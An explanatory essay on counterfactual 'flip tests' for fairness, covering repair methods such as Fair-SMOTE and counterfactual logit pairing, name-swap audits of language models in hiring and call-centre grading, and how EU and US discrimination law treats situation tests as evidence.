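### Removing people from the training data

Fair-SMOTE, which Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies published in 2021, deletes records instead of relabelling them. It first adds artificial records, which the SMOTE technique creates by blending similar real ones, until the data contain equal numbers of, say, men with a yes, men with a no, women with a yes and women with a no. It then trains a model, runs the flip test on the training records, deletes those whose prediction changes, and trains a new model on the rest.

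The designers of *FairMask* measured how well this works. All figures are percentages, except the parity gaps, which are in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Parity gap before | Parity gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census, sex | 20 | 18 | 83 | 79 | 18 | 20 |
| Adult Census, race | 9 | 16 | 84 | 79 | 9 | 11 |
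| COMPAS, sex | 28 | 21 | 65 | 65 | 14 | 9 |
| COMPAS, race | 24 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 14 | 13 |
| German Credit, sex | 14 | 18 | 70 | 58 | 11 | 9 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 31 | 13 | 80 | 80 | 26 | 22 |

Every repaired model in the table still has a flip rate above 10%, and in two rows the rate rose. The repaired models still receive the protected attribute and are not trained to ignore it. The reason for deleting the records is also weak, because a changed prediction shows that the first model used the attribute, but not that the outcome in that person's record was wrong.

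In *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran tested the deletion step separately from the artificial records. They used ten datasets and five kinds of model, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They applied deletion to the original data and to data resampled by each of six methods. Three of these methods gave each group the same ratio of favourable to unfavourable outcomes without changing the dataset's size, and the other three enlarged every subgroup to match the biggest.

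Deletion can discard a lot of data. With logistic regression and two protected attributes at once, it removed 10% to 24% of the original training records on the five datasets with reported figures. When it followed some of the methods that concentrate on people near the cut-off, it removed up to half of the COMPAS records.

These results are for deletion alone, without artificial records, and cover one protected attribute at a time. There were 75 comparisons, one for each combination of dataset, attribute and model.

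| Measure | Better after deletion | No significant difference | Worse after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, as a difference in rates | 41 | 30 | 4 |
| Equal chance of a correct yes | 37 | 34 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 51 | 20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2 | 38 | 35 |

Deletion usually improved parity or left it unchanged, but it often reduced accuracy. It was much less reliable after sampling. It brought the ratio of the groups' approval rates closer to one when the sampling had equalised the ratio of outcomes and the researchers treated one attribute at a time. It generally did not help after the methods that enlarged every subgroup. Fair-SMOTE ranked tenth of 14 methods on the approval-rate ratio, while the same sampling without deletion ranked seventh.

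Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues conclude that deletion does not consistently improve fairness. Their counts show how often a measure changed but not by how much. They also did not report flip rates for the repaired models, so we can't tell whether those models would pass the test used to choose which records to delete.

### Penalising the gap during training

A more direct method is to add the gap itself to the training loss. Garg and colleagues did this for a model that scores how likely an online comment is to be toxic. The protected attribute is the group a comment mentions, and the tester flips it by swapping one identity term for another. Without this addition, their model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

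Their definition of fairness is a flip test with a tolerance, applied to every swapped version of a comment. To bring a model closer to this, they add a penalty called counterfactual logit pairing. For each training comment x, the model minimises

prediction loss + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where x′ is the same comment with a different identity term and g is the logit, the logarithm of the odds that the comment is toxic. A larger λ makes gaps more expensive.

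The researchers trained on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the repair and holding out 12 others. They then measured the average score gap on short, non-toxic comments from another forum.

| Model | Average gap, terms used in the repair | Average gap, other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Swapped comments added to the training data | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
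| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |
| Identity terms replaced by one neutral marker | 0.000 | 0.090 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the gap for the terms it covered but reduced it only a little for others. It lowers the average gap without enforcing any particular ε, so some comments may still have large gaps. A developer who has promised a tolerance must therefore test the finished model against it.

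Hiding the identity terms closes the gap completely, but a model can pass this way and still misclassify both sentences. With the terms hidden, the model gave both example sentences a score of 0.61, so at a cut-off of 0.50 it would wrongly label both as toxic. The model with λ = 5 gave both a score of 0.14.

None of these repairs made the models noticeably worse at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. All the models scored between 0.962 and 0.964, where 1 is perfect. But that test used Wikipedia comments, which mention identity terms less often than comments from the other forum. On comments that do mention identity terms, the models with the smallest gaps recognised more harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. The model with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the unrepaired model had caught, and caught 20 that the unrepaired model had missed.

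Some of those losses come from the test's assumption that swapped comments deserve equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 missed comments did not deserve the same score as their swapped versions. The researchers tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029 because the model had learned to treat the identity terms as nearly interchangeable in all comments.

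A mild penalty had fewer side effects. Garg and colleagues compared error rates between comments mentioning different groups, though they did not report demographic parity. In the unrepaired model, the share of toxic comments caught differed by an average of 8.2 percentage points between groups, and the share of harmless comments recognised differed by 8.4. With a mild penalty (λ = 0.05), these differences shrank to 7.8 and 5.8 points. With a stronger one (λ = 5), the difference for harmless comments fell to 4.1 points, but the difference for toxic comments rose to 11.2.

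### The cost of an exact limit and of a tolerance

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, calculate how much accuracy a tolerance preserves when the goal is parity between groups. They let the groups' predictions differ by up to a chosen earthmover distance, or a variant of it. For two groups, the repair that adds the least error moves the predictions for people at the same percentile of each group towards their weighted average, like the correction that Xu and Strohmer studied. If the repair shrinks every difference in the same proportion, the extra squared error grows with the square of the reduction, so halving the gap adds a quarter as much squared error as closing it.

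Their simulations roughly matched this. Allowing half the original gap removed almost half of it in new data and raised error by about a quarter as much as exact parity did. In a simulated yes-or-no problem, accuracy fell from 76.7% before any repair to 70.2% under exact parity, but only to 74.6% with a tolerance that reduced the gap by about a third.

A model can also reach exact parity with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues predicted the incomes of 207,019 Californians and compared white and non-white people. The original model explained 58.2% of the variation in the logarithm of income. Enforcing exact parity on the data used to fit the repair lowered this by 0.8 percentage points and removed more than 90% of the gap in new data. Allowing about half the original gap to remain recovered about 61% of that loss.

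The same repair looks worse under the flip test. The original income model did not use race, so it would have passed a flip test on race automatically. The repaired model uses each person's percentile within their own racial group, so it can give different predictions to two people with the same x. Other repairs aimed at groups can have a far larger effect on the flip rate. The comparison in *FairMask* includes reject option classification, which adjusts the cut-off separately for each group. On the Bank Marketing data, it raised the flip rate from 31% to 69% while narrowing the parity gap by only one point. On the Heart Health data, it raised the flip rate from 7% to 97%.

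The arithmetic that Wang and colleagues use for two groups also works for the two versions of one person. Assume that the original scores are the true chances of repayment, that they differ by g, and that a fraction p of the people with this x are men. The cheapest way to reduce the gap to ε is to move the two scores towards their weighted average. This increases the expected squared error by

p(1 − p)(g − ε)²

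if g is larger than ε, and by nothing otherwise. With ε = 0, both versions get the weighted average, which is exactly the score that an ideal model trained without the attribute would give. Dropping the attribute is therefore the most accurate way to pass the strict test. Averaging with fixed weights of one half costs more whenever x reveals something about a person's sex, but it stops the model from using that information to stand in for the missing entry.

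For the five loan applicants, p is one half. The table lists each applicant's score as a man, then as a woman.

| Applicant | Original | Tolerance of 0.05 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| B | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.505, 0.505 |
| C | 0.71, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.63 | 0.655, 0.655 |
| D | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| E | 0.56, 0.47 | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.515, 0.515 |

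The exact repair adds about 0.0011 to the mean squared error, and the tolerated one about 0.0003. Both are tiny compared with the error of about 0.22 that remains even when every score is correct, because repayment is uncertain. But at a cut-off of 0.50, B and E still lose the loan as women under the tolerated repair, so the flip rate stays at 40%, whereas the exact repair reduces it to zero. A tolerance preserves much more accuracy when the original gaps are large, which is also when the model depends most on the protected attribute.

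## What has the test found in language models?

To run a flip test on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, testers have to change the words that reveal who someone is. They swap a first name, swap "he" for "she", or add a sentence stating the person's identity. They do this because a covering letter or the transcript of a phone call, unlike a loan file, has no entry for sex that they can change.

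### What else a name changes

It is clearest which attribute the tester changed when the prompt states the user's identity. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested career advice this way, beginning each request with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". But few people introduce themselves like this, and a model may respond differently to a stated identity than to one implied by a name.

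Names are more natural, but they signal several things at once. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) give the example of changing a call-centre agent's name from Michael to Priya and the pronouns from "he" to "she", which they count as a change of gender. But Priya is an Indian name, so a different result could be a response to the agent's sex, apparent origin or both. Changing Rahul to Priya would come closer to isolating sex. Names can also suggest age or social class, and experiments on human employers have the same problem.

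It also helps to know how often a model's decisions change when the new name signals the same race. If replacing Emily with Lakisha changes 5% of decisions, and replacing Emily with Anne also changes 5%, the flip rate for Lakisha is not evidence about race.

The rest of the text can also reveal a person's identity. A CV may mention a girls' school or a women's football club. Changing only the name can leave a man listed as captain of the women's team, but if the tester also edits the club, the two versions differ in more than the name.

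### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally picks each one at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Answers from models on shared servers can still vary at that setting, because tiny rounding differences sometimes change which token is most likely.

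In July 2026, Privacy International published *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two commercial AI recruitment platforms. It also found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

Some answers will change after a name swap even if the model ignores names, because its answers can vary between identical runs. Suppose a tester submits each of many job applications under two names and runs every version twice. If, on average, repeating a version unchanged gives a different answer 6% of the time and swapping the name gives a different answer 8% of the time, most of the changes after a swap would have happened without it.

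It doesn't follow that the name matters to only 2% of applicants. Let p be an application's chance of a yes under one name and q its chance under the other, and treat each run as an independent draw. Two runs under the first name disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run under each name disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from this leaves

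(p − q)².

The excess of two percentage points is therefore the average squared effect of the name. It could mean that the name completely determines the answer for 2% of applicants, or that for 8% of applicants one name guarantees a yes and the other gives a 50% chance of one. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to run each version many times and estimate p and q for each applicant.

A tolerance on the flip rate has to allow for the 6%. A limit of 5% would fail an equally noisy model that ignored names, while a limit of 10% would pass the model in the example even though names affect its answers. It makes more sense to limit the excess over the 6%. The model in the example would fail if that limit were one percentage point, for instance.

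For scores, the tester can average repeated runs before applying the tolerance ε. If a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, two runs of the same prompt will differ by more than 0.05 nearly half the time, so a tolerance of 0.05 is useless for single runs. Averaging 25 runs of each version makes a chance difference of more than 0.05 very rare.

The noise can still harm applicants. If a tool rejects an applicant on Monday but would have accepted them on Tuesday, they have a fair complaint, though not one about discrimination.

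### Grading call-centre staff

Companies increasingly use language models to grade how their staff handle calls. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer, and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers then altered the transcripts or added information about the agent, and used another model to check that the conversation still meant the same thing. They counted the answers that changed.

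The flip rate ranged from 5.4% for the most consistent model to 13.0% for the least consistent. These rates are averages over 13 kinds of change, most of which don't involve protected attributes, such as changes to the agent's politeness or past performance scores.

The average flip rate across the models was 6.8% when only gender changed and 6.0% when the name was changed to suggest a different ethnicity. Adding linguistic cues to the name change, such as a few words of Spanish for a Hispanic agent, raised the rate to 9.7%, but those cues change what the agent said as well as the agent's apparent ethnicity.

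Other results from the same experiment suggest that much of this comes from a general sensitivity to small edits. Making an agent's language more or less formal changed 7.1% of answers, slightly more than changing the agent's gender did. Adding irrelevant details, such as the time of the call, moved the confidence score by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 4.1 for gender. A model with no particular sensitivity to gender might still have had a flip rate of several per cent. The flip rate also does not show whether the models graded women more harshly than men.

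Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that larger models were generally more consistent, but that more accurate models were not necessarily fairer. Telling the models to be fair brought only modest improvements.

### Hiring audits and the direction of the gap

Counting the changes in each direction separately removes much of the noise. If names don't affect a model's decisions, random changes will favour each group about equally often and cancel out. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this approach to audit 14 models. They created pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex, and gave one a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model then gave a single "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

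Each model judged 24,024 pairs for about 6,000 real job advertisements, at a temperature of zero. These are the results for three of them. The paper gives the directional counts for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the counts for the other two follow from their totals and gaps.

| Model | Yes only for the white name | Yes only for the Black name | Flip rate | Gap in favour of white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
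| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | about 193 | about 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1,460 | about 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 points |

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, is about as large as the one Kline and colleagues found among big American employers. None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are weak given how many models the researchers tested.

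The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

Llama-3.1-8B treated the two applicants differently in 15% of pairs, but most of those differences cancelled out. They were not necessarily random. The model may have reacted to particular names, which the researchers drew from lists, or favoured white applicants for some jobs and Black applicants for others.

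Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation. The finding about later models is better supported, because other audits have also found preferences for women or minorities. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, had several models rate applications for teaching jobs and found that they slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs with male and female names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan that reviews this literature, reports that nearly all of them preferred women. It also describes the JobFair benchmark, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one of three industries.

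Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training, when developers adjust a model, partly to correct its biases, after it has learned from a vast amount of text. *How to detect bias in large language models*, Knowledge at Wharton's account of the same research, warns that the result may be an overcorrection and not a "fairness fix". Post-training is a plausible but unproven explanation. Running the same audit on a model before and after post-training would test it directly, but outsiders can do this only when a developer releases both versions.

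Developers have run paired tests on their own models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2 to make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, about people of different ages, sexes and races. Without special instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different names. The company reported that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. That figure leaves out every difference that the test did not class as a harmful stereotype, so it is not a flip rate.

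### An average gap of zero

Subtracting one direction from the other removes noise, but it also removes real effects that point in opposite directions. *Automating inequality?*, a November 2026 study in PNAS, shows how much this can hide.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had six language models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly assigned a gender in each prompt, then examined how models scored applicants and what salaries they suggested. Across the whole sample, the average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero.

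Within occupations, the models tended to mark women down in some male-dominated jobs and favour them in some female-dominated ones. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), which collects expert reactions to the study, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School puts the score gap at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. That gap is small, but in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

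Carrasco Farré therefore argues that auditors should test one occupation at a time. In a study of the Mexican labour market, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated more than 14,000 CVs across six occupational categories and switched only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when switched to men's, and men's CVs for nursing and primary school teaching jobs scored higher when switched to women's.

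The PNAS study also found that a classifier could identify the gender in the original prompt 81% of the time, even after the researchers removed direct references to gender from the CVs. The writing models had evidently described men and women differently. A flip test of the screening model cannot detect this difference, because swapping the name on a finished CV leaves the rest of the text unchanged, just as a test on a loan file leaves salary unchanged.

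The researchers can ask the writing model for CVs for men and for women and compare the results, so they don't need a speculative causal model to work out what a CV would have looked like for the other gender. They could never do this with a real applicant's salary.

SMC España reports that asking the models to be neutral made almost no difference, while asking them to favour women overcorrected by more than 20% of the score. More specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the written CVs, but some differences remained in how the models assessed them. But in 2023 the Anthropic researchers substantially reduced the gaps in Claude 2's decisions by adding statements such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. An employer can't assume that an instruction that worked on one model will work on another.

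### Salary advice, tone and other open-ended answers

Advice from a language model has no cut-off, but when it contains a number, a tester can compare the numbers. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) compared recommended salaries for otherwise identical job candidates. In 6,000 queries covering six combinations of occupation and age, describing the candidate as a man raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408. In a second experiment, where names were the only clue to gender, four models answered 20,000 queries each, and all four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model.

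Amiri-Margavi and colleagues sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B, repeating each one for eight people who differed in age group, gender and whether they were born in the United States or had immigrated. Neither model refused anybody, but GPT-4 used significantly more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", when it advised younger men. LLaMA's answers varied more widely in how positive they sounded.

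The audit collected only one answer per model for each combination of request and identity, so it can't separate the effect of an identity on a particular request from ordinary variation between runs. It can still detect an average difference across the 30 requests, because random variation should not consistently favour one identity. But 30 requests are few for comparing eight identities on several measures. The answers were also only roughly 120 to 150 words long, so a single extra "might" raises an answer's hedging rate by about 0.7 or 0.8 per 100 words. Repeating the audit would show whether the result for younger men can be reproduced.

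The result also depends on which outputs the tester compares. In another recruitment study, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) found that a model suggested similar job titles for men and women but described them with different adjectives. A test that compared only job titles would have missed this difference.

In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) present CAFFE, a more general procedure modelled on standard software testing. The tester records the prompt's purpose, any earlier conversation, the versions of the prompt, the model's settings and a threshold fairness score. CAFFE then scores how similar in meaning the model's answers to these versions are. The model passes if its score is at or above the threshold, so raising the threshold, unlike raising ε, makes the test stricter.

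In tests on models from the GPT, LLaMA and Mistral families, CAFFE improved the detection of violations by up to 60% compared with an earlier method. Recording the settings is a clear improvement because it lets another tester repeat the work. The similarity score is a less satisfactory measure of equal treatment. "Ask for $95,000" and "Ask for $115,000" are nearly the same sentence, but one is much worse advice. Two equally good answers can also use quite different words. Repeated answers to one prompt also differ, so a tester should measure how similar they are before setting the threshold.

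### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies found that models favour men and others that they favour women. Both can be right, because the studies tested different models, and Gao and colleagues found gaps in opposite directions even among OpenAI's models. The average also depends on which jobs the researchers include. If models favour women for nursing and men for truck driving, including more nursing jobs shifts the average towards women.

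The task may matter even more. Suppose a model scores a woman at 0.71 and an otherwise identical man at 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.50, both get an interview and the flip rate is zero. If the model has to choose one of them, it picks the woman every time. Studies that make a model choose between two candidates can therefore find a strong preference where studies that have it judge candidates separately find almost none. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI decisions about people* reports that the order of the candidates can also affect the choice.

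A model trained on text about a labour market in which men earn more may recommend higher salaries for men, even if post-training has made it favour women as candidates. That would explain why the salary results differ from the hiring results, but none of these experiments tested this explanation.

Employers can also use language models to rank CVs without asking a chatbot to judge them. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes simulations in which language models retrieved the CVs that best matched a job description. Some of these models discriminated significantly by race and gender, especially against Black men. This result is compatible with audits in which chatbots favoured Black applicants, because the two kinds of system process the text differently.

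Finally, how a test signals gender can change the result, so a single figure for "the bias of language models" would mean very little. In the PNAS study, stating an applicant's gender sometimes produced a different pattern from implying it with a name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that the framing of the task and gendered wording in job advertisements may also affect the direction of the bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which put ChatGPT in the role of a hiring manager, reasonably concludes that measuring a model's biases requires several kinds of question.

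### From a prompt to a hiring system

A prompt experiment can show that a model responds to a name under particular conditions. Gao and colleagues gave each model a short structured profile, told it to act as a hiring manager and allowed it a one-word reply. They switched off extended reasoning in some of the models that have it. An employer's system may use longer instructions, a different model or a scoring formula, and a recruiter may review its recommendations.

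It may also remove names before the model sees the application. The Manhattan Institute found that masking demographic information can reduce unfair treatment, but recommends that employers keep monitoring the outcomes for each group. The 81% result from the PNAS study supports this monitoring, because the rest of a CV can reveal the same information as the name. A name-swap test would not detect this problem, because a system that removes names passes it automatically.

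The most informative test therefore runs on the whole system, using its real instructions and settings and applications like those the employer receives. Even this test shows only how the system treats applications, not who gets hired. The PNAS experiments did not follow real applicants. The study of pymetrics examined real recommendations but could not rerun them with the applicant's race changed.

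Small gaps deserve more attention in a widely used model than in one recruiter, because employers who use the same model with similar instructions may all put the same applicant at a disadvantage. An applicant rejected by one recruiter may do better with another whose prejudices differ. A model update can also remove or reverse a gap, so employers need to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

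## What does the law make of a passed or failed test?

Discrimination law in Europe and the United States recognises two main kinds of complaint. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. A warehouse that rejects women discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everybody when the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. A warehouse that hires only people over 180 cm tall may discriminate indirectly, since far fewer women than men are that tall. The closest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

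A failed flip test is mainly evidence of direct discrimination, because the tester changed only the applicant's sex or race. Unequal approval rates mainly support a claim of indirect discrimination, so an applicant complaining about the pymetrics hiring models' unequal recommendation rates, for example, would normally allege disparate impact.

Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect determines which defences are available. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) explains that an EU employer can rarely justify direct discrimination. An employer accused of indirect discrimination can defend an algorithm by showing that it serves a legitimate aim, such as measuring how well staff perform, and that no less discriminatory option would do. Saving money is unlikely to be a sufficient aim on its own. If a less biased and equally accurate system is reasonably available,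 the employer should use it. In the United States, an employer has to show that a practice with a disparate impact is job related and consistent with business necessity.

Lawyers disagree about how much a model's accuracy proves. Philipp Hacker argued in 2018 that an accurate model will probably outperform any human alternative, which would give employers a convincing defence. Kelly-Lyth replies that if managers favour men, a model that predicts who will win promotion can be very accurate simply by reproducing their preferences. She suggests that courts could make employers explain why the traits the model selects for matter for the job. That seems the better rule, though she accepts that existing case law may not require it.

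### Proxies and direct discrimination

A passed flip test does not rule out direct discrimination. Under EU law, treating a woman worse because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A model that ignores the sex entry but deducts points for pregnancy still passes a flip test on sex.

In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council's swimming pool was free to anyone who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only meant to help pensioners. A model that applied the council's rule would pass a flip test that changed Mr James's sex but left "below pension age" in his file. A test that also updated his pension status would detect the problem, because a woman of 61 would have reached pension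 age.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lawyers focus too narrowly on indirect discrimination when they deal with algorithms, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, take up this argument and point out that the distinction matters because an employer that discriminates directly generally cannot offer an objective justification.

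It is hard to decide which proxies should count. If every correlated attribute counted, almost any rule with unequal effects would be direct discrimination, and employers would lose the defence of justification. At 61, pension status separated men from women exactly, whereas a postcode separates racial groups only loosely. Some proxies fall in between. Reuters reported in 2018 that a recruiting tool Amazon had abandoned marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most of the people it penalised for this were presumably women, but most women's CVs would not contain the word.

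A failed flip test can also have a lawful explanation. EU law lets employers justify direct discrimination by age in more circumstances than discrimination by sex or race, so if a system failed the test when age was changed, the reasons for using age need a closer look.

The law often restricts the use of sex and race more than counterfactual fairness does. In the car insurance example, the fairer model used race to correct a misleading proxy. European insurers cannot make the equivalent correction with sex. Since December 2012, following the *Test-Achats* ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, they have had to ignore sex when setting individual premiums, even if it predicts claims. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, even to achieve demographic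 parity.

American claims of disparate treatment normally require proof of intent, whereas European law has no such requirement, according to the 2018 *Handbook on European Non-Discrimination Law*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and the Council of Europe. An American employer that feeds race into its model has chosen to use race. An employer whose chatbot responds differently to the name Lakisha can argue that it never intended this, and a failed flip test does not by itself prove intent. That argument is weaker if the employer kept using the chatbot after seeing the result.

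Group statistics can also support a claim of direct discrimination. *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings* (Ringelheim, 2019) gives the example of an employer that has hired few or no workers of the complainant's ethnic origin over a long period.

### Who can bring a case

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, for housing, the argument that testers lose nothing because they do not want the job or the flat. Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester for a fair housing group near Richmond, Virginia, said that she had asked a landlord about flats four times in 1978. Each time, the landlord told her that it had none but told white testers that it had vacancies. The Court held that a false answer would injure Coleman even if she expected it and had no plan to move, because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about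 available housing.

Coleman's white colleague, Kent Willis, could not sue as a tester because he had received truthful answers. The fair housing group could sue if the landlord's conduct had impaired its counselling and referral work. Coleman's claim as a tester failed because she brought it more than 180 days after her last visit.

The ruling depends on the wording of the Fair Housing Act, so it does not automatically extend to jobs. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, announced in 1990 that it would accept complaints from testers. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed over whether testers can themselves sue employers. In 2024, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Supreme Court refused to let organisations sue merely because they had spent money opposing a defendant's actions. The value of the evidence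 is less in doubt. In testimony to the EEOC, Bendick described paired tests as the clearest demonstration of disparate treatment in hiring, and in his 2007 survey he reported that campaigners had used them in legal action to change employers' behaviour.

In EU law, a discrimination case does not always need an identifiable victim. The owner of the Belgian company Feryn said he would not hire non-white workers because his customers wanted only white Belgians. Belgium's equality body, a public agency that promotes equal treatment, sued the company. The Court of Justice held in 2008 that the agency did not have to name anyone the company had turned away. In France, unions and associations can start a case in place of the victims, according to the national equality body, the Défenseur des droits (2023).

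European courts have treated testers who sue for themselves less consistently. In 2008, Sweden's Supreme Court held that a group of Swedish law students who had tested nightclubs and restaurants could claim damages, though a court could reduce the sum because they had not really wanted to get in. In *Kratzer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that EU employment law did not protect a lawyer who had applied for a job solely to bring a discrimination complaint, and that such an application could be an abuse of rights. The ruling concerned the lawyer's own claim, and a genuine applicant who cites someone else's test is in a different position. The Council of Europe handbook nevertheless presents the ruling as a different approach to situation testing.

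### How the burden of proof shifts

People who suffer discrimination seldom have proof of the decision-maker's reasons, so EU law divides the burden of proof between the two sides. Ringelheim describes two stages. The claimant first has to establish a prima facie case, meaning "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The respondent then has to prove that it did not break the law, and loses if it cannot.

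Ireland's Labour Court held in 2008 that a claimant can pass the first stage with facts from which someone could reasonably infer discrimination, even if discrimination is not the most likely explanation. But in most EU countries, a woman cannot establish a prima facie case simply by showing that an employer rejected her. She needs some evidence connecting the rejection with her sex, and a paired test can provide it.

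In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, but that a court could count the company's refusal to tell her towards a presumption of discrimination.

In American disparate treatment cases, the burden of proof stays with the claimant. Once she has a prima facie case, the employer only has to state a legitimate reason for its decision. She must then prove that this reason is a pretext. The same test result may therefore help a claimant more in a European court, where an employer loses if it cannot disprove the presumption of discrimination.

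Claims of indirect discrimination usually start from statistics, and European courts have not set a threshold for how large a disparity must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years with the same employer. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court indicated that this gap was too small to show indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller one might be enough if it persisted for a long time. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, which also satisfies the American four-fifths rule.

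In a European case, a rejected applicant can cite a situation test of the same employer to support her other evidence, or a tester can sue and rely mainly on the test itself. Ringelheim, citing Isabelle Rorive's 2009 study *Proving Discrimination Cases*, lists Britain, the Netherlands, France, Denmark, Finland and Sweden among the countries that have admitted such tests as evidence. As of 2019, nobody in Ireland had used one in a discrimination case.

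A court can admit a test as evidence without treating it as decisive. France's Court of Cassation accepted testing in criminal proceedings in 2005, but French courts generally want other evidence as well, and in criminal cases the burden of proof does not shift to the defendant. A 2017 ordinance in the Brussels region allows officials, victims and organisations supporting them to test employers, but only if they already have grounds for suspicion and the test does not provoke discrimination.

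### A flip test as evidence

The tester cases in the handbook and in Ringelheim's work concern decisions made by people, and both works predate the use of chatbots in hiring. A claimant with a flip test who relied on these cases would have to argue by analogy.

The analogy works well in some respects. EU law defines direct discrimination by comparison with how another person is, has been or "would be" treated in a comparable situation, so the comparator can be hypothetical. A woman who reruns her own application as a man's is a genuine applicant, which avoids the problem in *Kratzer*. The respondent can't claim that the two files differ in some unrecorded way, but it could still object that the tester used a different version of the model, that a language model's answers vary at random, or that a recruiter made the final decision.

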